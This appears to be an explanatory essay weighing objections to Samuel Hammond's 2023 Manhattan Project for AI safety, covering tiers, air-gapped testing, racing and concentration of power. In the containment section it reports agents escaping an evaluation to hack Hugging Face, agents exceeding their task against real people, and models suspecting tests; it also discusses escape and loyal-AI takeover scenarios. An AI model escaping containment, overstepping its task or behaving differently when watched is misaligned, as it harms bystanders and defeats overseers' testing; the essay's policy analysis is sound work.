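# Objections to Samuel Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety, and his replies

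## What did Hammond propose in 2023?

In a Politico op-ed in May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond argued that the US government should run a research programme on AI safety modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Under his plan, officials would bring the leading AI companies into a joint venture, build secure data centres, and study the most powerful AI systems there. Hammond added detail a week later, on 15 May, in a follow-up post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

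Critics of Manhattan Projects for AI argue that they would speed up dangerous AI, turn its development into a security race and concentrate control over it. They also call the atomic bomb a poor comparison. Few responded to Hammond by name. Many had in mind an AGI race project, an idea that spread from 2024 on, in which a government tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Hammond's project was instead meant for safety research, although it also involved building very powerful models.

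Hammond came to AI from social policy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026), he was previously director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank, and an economist for the Canadian government. The foundation hired him when it was still called Lincoln Network. The announcement, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, gave him a brief covering state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and disruptive technologies such as AI. The 2023 proposal reflects both interests.

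The op-ed appeared during a few weeks of unusual public alarm about AI. An open letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak had called for a six-month halt to the training of large AI models. Hammond had written an essay about the letter, listed on his American Affairs author page, *Samuel Hammond*. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had just left Google and was warning that machines smarter than people might take control. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of the top AI companies at the White House, a meeting Hammond dismissed as "tea and biscuits".

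Others made the same comparison. In *Better Call Geoff*, published on 6 May, Leslie (2023) used Hinton's resignation to call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. According to Hammond, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Judea Pearl had informally endorsed the idea. Later that month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problems of safe AI before anyone builds AGI.

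### The forecast behind the hurry

Hammond based his case for haste on forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. He wrote that as little as two years earlier, the forecast for "weak" AGI had been around 2040. By May 2023 it had moved to 2026, with "strong" AGI, which includes robotic abilities, expected about five years later. After that he expected superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

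The op-ed described weak AGI as a single system able to compete with a typical college-educated person "on most tasks". The Metaculus question is a good deal narrower than that. Its wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, requires one unified system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot competition;
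- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

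A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most graduate jobs. It could also do excellent scientific work and fail because of the Atari game. In 2023 the conversation test looked like the main obstacle. A post on the forum LessWrong that May, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, pointed out that it is the only adversarial test of the four, because judges can keep probing any weak point they find. In the prize's finals, four judges each questioned a bot and a person side by side in four 25-minute rounds, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

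The question, which Anthony (2020) posted as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was still open in the second half of 2026. Metaculus then showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The median had been 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and June 2028 in an earlier 2026 snapshot. For the companion question on strong AGI, the median in the second half of 2026 was November 2030, close to the 2031 date implied by Hammond's op-ed.

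So the forecast of weak AGI in 2026 looks about a year early by the question's own terms. That is weak evidence about AI, though, because the result depends so much on individual tests. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that models had already met three of the four and that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). However, he credited three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted. In November 2026 Hammond went further in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, calling current frontier models superintelligent "by any commonsense definition"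 and citing their mathematical discoveries and their ability to work in large teams for weeks. The 2023 forecast has held up well as a warning of how quickly AI would advance.

Given a date that close, Hammond thought the normal channels of government were useless. Federal agencies usually consult one another at length before they act, and they must publish most draft rules and take public comments before the rules take effect. This process can take years. In the follow-up post, he also predicted that industries with the most to lose from AI would capture the rule-making, and that lawmakers would spend their effort on algorithmic bias and music royalties while neglecting far larger risks. The European Union was then considering a ban on unlicensed language models, which Hammond thought would hurt open-source research without stopping anyone who meant harm. He therefore preferred a project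 with a mission, outside the regulatory process.

### Why the government should pay

Besides urgency, Hammond gave an economic reason for taxpayers to fund the work, even though the companies building AI have plenty of money. Knowing how to make a large model safe helps everyone, including the competitors of whoever paid to find out. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good, and they expect private firms to spend too little on it. Hammond described a "basic market failure" in which few researchers had unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still had the computing power to test them thoroughly. As a result, knowledge of how models work lagged behind what they could do.

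The example in the follow-up post comes from interpretability, research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. For only about 1,000 of them did the explanation account for 80% or more of what the neuron did. One reason is that training packs many features into a limited number of neurons, so a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs. This makes a model efficient but hard to interpret. A developer could in principle accept worse performance to get a more interpretable model, but Hammond saw no company rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. OpenAI's method also requires a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it can't be used on the strongest model available.

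This is a good argument for public spending on safety research but a weaker one for the rest of the plan, since grants and free computing time for outside researchers would also help close the gap. Companies were also already spending something on this research. Hammond counted the major AI companies among the leading organizations working on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend), alongside small independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. He wanted these groups to help set the project's research priorities, or even to run the project, so that it would not crowd them out.

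### The five functions

The op-ed gave the project five functions, and the follow-up post expanded on most of them.

**Coordination among companies.** The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and write shared safety protocols, which Hammond hoped would prevent an arms race between them. The follow-up more bluntly calls for officials to compel the companies to cooperate in a joint public-private venture, supervised by the Department of Energy or another civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The venture would first agree on national safety protocols and decide which work falls outside its scope.

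**Air-gapped government data centres.** With the companies' help, the government would speed up construction of its own high-security data centres. These would be air-gapped, meaning physically separated from outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond suggested the Energy Department's AI office oversee them.

Hammond's plan would compel companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to use the secure facilities to train and test any model that posed a safety risk. This is the most coercive part of the plan. In the follow-up, Hammond did not say which law would give officials this power or who would own the results.

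Hammond proposed testbeds where academics and other outside scientists could study the insides of large models like GPT-4, which for the most part only the companies' own staff could do. He presented this as an expansion of the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to give researchers computing power and data. Only some of the new data centres would be secret. The others would serve mainly as what he called a "jobs program" for interpretability, much of which still takes a lot of human labour. Funding could go through competitions like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or through small organizations each set up to solve one problem.

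Hammond proposed a **government cloud**, where agencies would train advanced models for their own use on government computers. He expected AI to change public administration much as the internet had around 2000, and did not want sensitive government data stored on a company's servers. He also intended the cloud as a hedge against "runaway corporate power".

The public-goods argument supports the testbeds most directly. The proposals for coordination and compulsion respond to a separate worry, that competing companies will cut corners even when they know how to be careful. The cloud is more about privacy and bargaining power than safety research, and a government could build one without adopting any of the other proposals.

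### Green, orange and red

The project would compel companies to cooperate, and in the follow-up Hammond proposed three tiers to determine how much of their work it would affect. He borrowed the tiers from the safety levels that govern biology laboratories.

A company that sells a contract-review tool running on GPT-4 would fall under green, because it is using or extending an existing model. It could carry on without asking anyone. Hammond expected green to cover virtually all commercial AI products of the time. A chapter heading in an interview from later that month, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright and Hammond, 2023), reflects the same attitude: "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom".

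If the company then decided to train its own model, slightly more powerful than GPT-4, it would move to orange. It would have to disclose its plans confidentially, submit to safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. These obligations would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, whether or not it had joined the project.

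Finally, suppose the company plans a very large training run, the computation that produces a model. A run's size roughly indicates how powerful the model will be, and a run above some threshold counts as red. The company could then carry it out only if it was one of the participating companies with clearance, and only in a secured government data centre under official oversight. Red also covers making a model more dangerous in order to study it, which Hammond compared to gain-of-function research, where virologists do the same with a virus.

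Hammond left the exact boundaries to negotiation with expert input and expected them to change. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date when someone finds a more efficient way to train models. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computation, the threshold has to fall by half to cover that model.

The orange tier has become outdated faster than the others. Hammond defined it by reference to GPT-4, which new models passed long ago. If left unchanged, the threshold would now subject almost every serious new model to audits and bar American companies from releasing the weights of any of them. That fits poorly with his complaint in the same post that European rules are stifling open-source research. Hammond might reply that the threshold was always supposed to move. But he discusses lowering a threshold as training gets more efficient, and gives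 no rule for raising one as frontier capabilities become common.

### Models beyond the commercial frontier

In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) observed that people who ask for a Manhattan Project for AI may want the government to advance the technology or to constrain it. A reader of the op-ed could conclude that Hammond mainly wanted to constrain it. The passages on data centres are about containment. Those on experiments mention testing larger models and "pushing models to their limits", but do not make clear who would build the models or how far ahead of industry they would be.

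Hammond's follow-up post made clear that he wanted the government to pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that researchers might have reason to think dangerous, to learn what such models can do years before companies could afford them. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, about 120 times as much. He asked for several billion, enough for training runs at least ten times as expensive as GPT-4's and with no obvious commercial use. Some of the research would involve deliberately training models to behave badly, an idea Hammond took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and considered too risky for a private company. Hammond accepted that such a training run might lead straight to superintelligence, and preferred to find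 that out under controlled conditions.

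## Would the project speed up the dangers it was meant to study?

Hammond wanted the government to train models that no company could yet afford. The world's most powerful model would then exist some years earlier than it otherwise would. Staff from the AI companies would do much of the work under official oversight, and in his Foundation for American Innovation post, Hammond also wanted them to draw up a shared roadmap for the strongest models. Those people would take what they learned back to their commercial jobs. Spies might also steal it, and even news that a very large training run had worked would encourage investors to pay for the next one. Companies would then build dangerous AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

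This objection applies most easily to an AGI race project, which is meant to reach AGI sooner. Hammond's project would also slow companies down, because the red tier would stop them from carrying out their largest runs anywhere except a government site. Gus Docker, who hosts a podcast for the Future of Life Institute (the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause), interviewed Hammond later that year, and The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, reposted the interview as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. Docker suggested that combining the companies' efforts would let the government slow capabilities research and spend more on alignment. Hammond agreed, but added that the companies could still pursue their commercial products. Whether the project would bring dangerous AI sooner depends on how much the red tier would slow companies compared with how much they would learn from the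 project's own models, and Hammond didn't estimate either effect.

### Could a test cause the disaster?

Docker then raised with Hammond the more direct danger of AI gain-of-function research. In such research, Docker said, scientists might make a model better at pursuing goals on its own, or induce it to deceive, and then watch what it does in a simulated environment. Docker said it would be "a tragic and ironic death for humanity" if researchers built a model to see whether it would destroy people, and it escaped and did so.

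Hammond hoped researchers could seal off AI experiments much more tightly than biology experiments, because they can't inhale a model or track it out of the lab on a shoe as they can a virus. He suggested running some of the riskiest tests inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers, so that a model that escaped one simulation would only reach another. He also argued that people would do this research anyway, and that an air-gapped facility was a better place for it than the open internet. As an example of the alternative, he cited AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, which Microsoft had just released for anyone to use.

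AutoGen is hard to classify under Hammond's plan. It builds agents out of existing models, so it would seem to belong in the green tier. Yet Hammond told Docker that all such work is gain-of-function research, which belongs in the red tier. He admitted that it is hard to draw a line between work that is intentionally dangerous and work whose dangers people pretend not to see. If AutoGen counts as green, the project would add dangerous experiments in secure buildings while replacing very few of those already happening in the open. If it counts as red, a lot of ordinary software development would have to move into government data centres, which Hammond didn't want.

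The comparison with viruses also understates the risk of theft, because a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy any number of times. Hammond took this risk seriously. He told Docker that outsiders had little insight into security at the AI companies, and cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people should assume Chinese spies were already inside all of them. A government site would probably have better security, but it would recruit from those same companies, and its models would be more valuable to thieves.

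Hammond gave no figure for how often a test might go wrong, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without the project, and that what the project learns would cut this by a fifth, to 8%. The tests would then be worth running only if their own chance of causing a catastrophe was below about 2%. Now suppose that leaked methods also bring dangerous AI forward, and that the lost preparation time raises the underlying risk from 10% to 12%. Cutting 12% by a fifth gives 9.6%, only 0.4 points below the risk without the project, so the tests' chance of causing a catastrophe would now have to be below about 0.4%. A small amount of acceleration can therefore use up most of the project's benefit, even if containment is very good.

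### Containment and testing in 2026

Hammond had no real incidents to draw on in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated got out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR examined the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Government testers of advanced AI models have had trouble too. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run. It was ready to resume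 most testing by the start of October.

Both incidents partly support Hammond, because a real air gap should have prevented them. He wanted protection during training and testing as well as after release, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge during development. However, AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools that a real attacker would have. Researchers who cut a model off completely learn less about what it could do outside. A government laboratory would face the same pressure to make its tests realistic, and a mistake there would involve a stronger model.

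Hammond's idea of letting a model escape into a simulated world has a different weakness, which is that the model may suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent model usually considered that it might be under test. Researchers would learn something important if the model tried to escape, whatever it suspected, but if it behaved well, they couldn't tell whether it would do the same when it believed the situation was real. The tests Hammond proposed are therefore better at finding danger than at ruling it out, and a government that treated a clean result as permission to continue could move faster than it should.

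### Is AGI coming anyway?

Much of Hammond's case depends on the claim that AGI will arrive with or without the project. In the Foundation for American Innovation post, he expected the cost of training large models to keep falling, and thought that only an "implausible, world-wide crackdown" could stop AI research. He also made the argument to Docker by comparing AI to the economist Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about population growth and scarce resources. Simon bet that high prices for raw materials would lead people to find more of them, and he didn't need to know which new technology would make that possible. Hammond likewise thought that so much money was going into the search for better AI methods that someone would find them within ten years or so.

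This argument works as long as people are free to keep looking. High oil prices lead to more drilling where governments allow it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats building AGI as a decision humanity has yet to make, and calls for blocking the development of both AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, was writing about AI development in general, not Hammond's proposal, but his point applies directly to it. If governments can choose not to build AGI, a government project that trains the most powerful models does more than prepare for something inevitable.

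Even if Hammond is right that AGI is inevitable, his reply does not fully answer the acceleration objection, which is about when AGI arrives. Three more years of alignment research could matter a great deal. Hammond needs to show that the project would advance safety research more than capabilities. The testbeds for outside researchers might well do that, since they would use existing models. The same case is harder to make for training runs far beyond anything on the market.

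His reply to calls for a pause has a similar gap. In his Politico op-ed *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Hammond (2023) called a pause the only other serious proposal, said that even many tech skeptics considered it unrealistic, and added that it might be counterproductive. He argued that researchers understood little about how powerful AI could go wrong and would learn more by testing larger models.

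The letter's proposed pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so researchers could have gone on studying GPT-4 and earlier models. They still couldn't explain most of the neurons in GPT-2, and building bigger models would not have solved that problem. Hammond's argument applies better to behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, which might not appear until models are more capable. If so, a long pause would leave researchers unable to study the problems that worry them most.

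Hammond's plan and a pause are more alike in enforcement than he suggests. Under the red tier, the government would have to find every very large training run in the country and stop any outside its own sites. A domestic pause would need the same inspectors and threshold. The falling training costs that make a pause hard to maintain would weaken the red tier too, and Hammond seems to accept this in the longer run. He told Docker that safety rules designed around today's computing costs would probably break down by the 2040s, when people might be able to train something like GPT-5 at home. Still, companies would have less reason to cheat or lobby against the red tier than against a pause, because they could still carry out their largest runs at government sites.

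### What would it cost to see years ahead?

Hammond's most distinctive reply is that the project would give officials time to prepare. He told Docker that building a supercomputer is like borrowing from the future, because it shows what smartphones will be able to do in 20 years. A government willing to lose money on a huge training run would get a similar preview of AI.

In 2023, the $24 billion cost of the original Manhattan Project would have paid for about 120 training runs like GPT-4's. Hammond called that amount "pocket change" for the US government, a sixth of what he said it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic. With Docker, he asked when the first $200 billion training run would happen. That run would cost a thousand times as much as GPT-4 and more than eight times as much as the original project.

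Private spending has since grown enormously. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, its customers spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's budget about every 19 days. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue comes from many buyers and its chips run finished models as well as training new ones, so no company is putting anything like this amount into one training run. Still, the several billion dollars Hammond asked for in the follow-up post would no longer put the government far ahead of the market.

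Suppose the cost of the largest commercial training run doubles every year, as Nvidia's revenue just did. A government that spends ten times as much as the leading company would then be a little more than three years ahead of it. In 2023 that meant a run costing about $2 billion. If the largest private run now costs, say, $5 billion, the same lead requires $50 billion, or twice the cost of the Manhattan Project for one model. A $200 billion run would be about five years ahead. The government could therefore still stay years ahead of companies, but only by spending at the level Hammond mentioned to Docker. The project could also speed AI up because an order for that many chips would probably lead chipmakers to expand production, and AI companies could later buy the extra output.

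The project would also give the government less foresight than these figures suggest. Hammond told Docker that researchers were finding better training methods almost every week, and that companies adopted the ones that suited them. A commercial model built three years from now will use methods that nobody has today. A government that scaled up current methods would learn the effects of more computing power but not of those new methods.

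Hospitals, banks and most of Congress could not use the project's warnings to prepare if officials kept the results secret. But if officials published them, AI companies everywhere would learn which abilities to expect from a larger model and that building one was worth the investment. It would help if officials announced what a model can do without explaining how they built it, but the announcement alone would still attract investment.

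### Would it provide grounds for stopping?

The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Hammond wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation post that if Yudkowsky's followers are right about how hard alignment is, then people are "dead anyway", or the project will provide "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down".

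Alignment might also be very hard but solvable with another ten years of work, in which case a project that brings superintelligence forward could cause a disaster that people would otherwise have avoided. Governments might agree to stop on weaker evidence than a near-catastrophe. The project would provide grounds for stopping only if the model misbehaved visibly while it was still weak enough to contain.

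Even then, somebody has to act on the evidence. Hammond thought a pause was unrealistic in 2023, so he must believe that a frightening laboratory result would change what is politically possible. That's plausible, but recent experience is not very encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that the Hugging Face hack gained mass attention and prompted global debate about oversight. Yet in October, AISI still described capability progress as rapid and continued. AISI did stop its own riskiest tests, but it needed no one else's agreement to do so. An AI caught trying to take control would be much more alarming than a hack, so the kind of result Hammond had in mind might have more effect. But it would come from a secret government site, so rival companies and countries would have reason to doubt it.

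### Hammond's later views

A year after the op-ed, Hammond published *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) on his blog, Second Best. He argued that the spread of AI is inevitable but superintelligence is not. He thought creating a superintelligence would be "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", however hard alignment turned out to be. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to bring state collapse or regime change even in the best case. He also wanted the government to monitor the leading AI companies closely, and defended safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million.

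Hammond did not present this as a retraction, and much of it fits the 2023 plan. Required tests and disclosures resemble the orange tier, and he had always distinguished AGI from the superintelligence that might follow. But the theses are hard to reconcile with the project's largest training runs. In 2023 Hammond was willing to risk creating a superintelligence under controlled conditions because researchers might catch an unfriendly one misbehaving. His 2024 reasoning implies that a friendly one is also a threat. A run that produced a perfectly obedient superintelligence would count as a success for alignment but leave the government with a machine he expected to destabilize the country.

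Monitoring companies' models during development gives officials less warning than building a model several years ahead of the market would, but it doesn't make the dangers arrive sooner.

In a later interview in *The Narrow Path*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, a host said Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Hammond replied that he had called for one for AI safety. In the same exchange, he said it would be "very dangerous" for the federal government to build AI in a secret five-gigawatt data centre. He thought this would also slow progress, because the companies would move much faster than the Department of Defense.

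Hammond was criticising something close to an AGI race project, and his own plan had a different purpose. But his plan also included top-secret government data centres for the most powerful models, and he had told Docker that the Defense Department should be involved. His point about speed also weakens the promise of early warning, because if companies build faster than the government, a government laboratory can stay years ahead of them only by holding them back.

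## Would it start a security race and concentrate control of AI?

The government would have to hold AI companies back to stay years ahead of them, and Hammond's plan would have given officials the power to do so. Critics of government AI projects worry that rival countries might see a safety laboratory with that power as a bid for dominance. They also worry about who would control that power at home.

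### Bypassing normal politics

Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a security threat so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, this typically depends on a perceived threat to survival, a sense of urgency and a readiness to bypass established norms. Once people believe in the threat, a government can use it to justify authoritarian measures, whether or not the threat is real. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht places technologies on a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end, energy production in the middle and microelectronics towards the other.

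Hammond took his project's name from the far end of that spectrum, and his 2023 texts contain all three elements. In the op-ed, he wrote that many experts on global risk consider uncontrolled AI the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out, and cited a forecast that AGI was three years away. He told readers not to count on "the normal channels of government", and wanted a leader like General Leslie Groves, who ran the original project in what Hammond called an "aggressive, top-down" style. Later that year he told Docker, approvingly, that Groves and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer "broke all the rules", and that a modern government would have invited bids and ended up with half a bomb after 20 years.

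His view of who should be in charge also shifted. In May 2023 he wanted a civilian agency, such as the Department of Energy, to supervise the project. In the interview with Docker, he wanted the Defense Department involved in the riskiest work, and said that bringing the companies' research into the department would force them to disclose everything they were doing. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the Energy Department also maintains the US nuclear arsenal. But *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) points out that securitization theory explains why AI became a security issue better than it explains what institutions then do about it. The choice of institution matters here because a defence ministry that pays for the world's most powerful model will probably ask what the model could do in a war.

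In Hammond's favour, the threat he described was AI itself, and neither the op-ed nor the follow-up post mentions China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears to distinguish protecting humanity from a threat from protecting one nation against another. Sears argued that governments failed to deal with existential threats in the 20th century because they put protecting their own nations first. Hammond began with protecting humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that an international agency enforce safety tiers like Hammond's, and Hammond thought the United States should develop such a system at home first.

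By the time of his interview with the Center for Humane Technology, however, Hammond's most basic policy recommendation was to do "whatever it takes" to keep the West ahead in AI. He did not present the safety project as a way to do that, but a government with the same priorities might well use it for that.

### From a safety project to a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hammond had already used almost the same name for a project on AI safety research. The commission need not have taken the name from him, since he had himself called "a Manhattan Project for X" a cliché of American politics.

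The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that an AGI race would be a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) reasoned that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race would leave no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, healthcare and defence instead.

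Tegmark was answering the commission, and his point about haste is weaker against Hammond, whose project had no foreign rival to beat and would have reduced competition among American companies. Tegmark's point about control still applies, because Hammond was willing to risk a training run that led straight to superintelligence, and if nobody can control the result, it makes little difference whether its builders rushed. Hammond has since moved closer to Tegmark's view. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he saw no need for a single system that surpasses people in every way, and agreed that building AI as a tool would be safer.

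Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that they make racing self-defeating. These are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might prefer a limited attack on its data centres to letting it finish. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be catastrophic for its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people could overpower the rest of their country.

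Secrecy doesn't solve this problem. If foreign spies can steal the research, their country keeps pace and the race achieves little, but if they can't, their government has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does.) In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back earns 10*p* points on average and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Less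 lopsided payoffs would require more trust, but in any trust dilemma a country's choice depends on what it believes the other is doing.

Hammond's project could damage that trust even though it was not a race to build AGI. Chinese officials would see the US government moving the country's largest training runs to top-secret sites, perhaps with the Defense Department involved. They could detect the data centres much more easily than verify their purpose. Letting in foreign inspectors might reassure them, but it would be hard to combine with the secrecy Hammond wanted.

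Good safety research could also make racing more attractive. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It rates the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If the risk of losing control were 30%, it would hold back, so research that cut that risk to 10% would lead it to build. This is true of any successful alignment research, including the work companies already do, so it's not a reason to avoid the research, but it does mean that a safety project also needs some agreement with rivals.

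In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage a country's bid for dominance. They say major powers can already threaten one another's AI projects with cyberattacks and other means, so a country that seeks dominance should expect the others to disable its project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and say they are analysing it, not calling for attacks. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported their argument as a warning that the Manhattan Project approach could backfire.

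Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race, but give reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Hammond agrees, and told the Center for Humane Technology that China was racing to build automated factories, not an "AI sky god".

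The sabotage argument therefore applies to Hammond's project only if the project gets far ahead. Rivals would have little reason to attack a government site that tested models like those already on the market, but much more reason to attack one that trained models several years ahead of the market, whatever its purpose. And if China isn't racing, the United States has a lot to lose by giving it a reason to start.

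### One project or several?

How much the project would concentrate control at home depends on how much AI development it would absorb. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers the extreme case, a merger of all Western AGI development. It does not discuss Hammond. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall effect very uncertain.

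A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, as Hammond hoped his venture would. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it seems, because regulation could also slow separate companies, and competition gives them reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research. By pooling their computing power, Western developers might gain a bigger lead over China and have more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralizing its own development or blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. Pausing would be less difficult for Hammond's project because its official purpose was safety.

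The case for centralizing is stronger for preventing theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, but it is also a more valuable target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide or require strong security at several companies. RAND's finding therefore supports government help with security but doesn't show that the government needs to host the work.

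Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Without competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems. The people in charge could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, or secretly train it to be loyal to them, and then use it to seize control of the country. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power in return for less racing.

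Hammond's project would be much less centralized than a full merger, because companies would go on selling their own products and training models below the red threshold. Forethought itself suggests a similar arrangement, in which companies stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. It also suggests a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares models close to the state of the art with private companies. Hammond never said what would happen to a red-tier model after testing. If the company that trained it could sell it, the government site would work like a compulsory testing facility. If not, the government would have the most powerful models to itself.

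The red tier would also protect established companies from competition, because a start-up couldn't compete at the frontier until officials cleared it. Those companies would help write the safety protocols, too. Hammond warned that incumbents in other industries would capture AI regulation, and his plan would give the leading AI companies a similar opportunity.

### Would control concentrate anyway?

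Hammond first replies to the objection about concentrated control that companies would keep their commercial work and outside researchers would get free computing power. These measures would spread the benefits of existing AI more widely, but they wouldn't give outsiders any say over the models in the secret data centres.

His better reply is that control may concentrate without a government project. He told Docker that OpenAI's nonprofit structure and Anthropic's public benefit trust were contingency plans in case either company built AGI first and gained runaway market power. He argued that if the companies themselves expected ordinary competition to break down, it would make sense for the government to bring them together in a joint venture.

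Forethought doubts that a single winner is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. By September 2026 no company dominated the market. Four large companies were selling subscriptions to rival chatbots, and some of their customers were suing them, alleging that they cooperated too closely.

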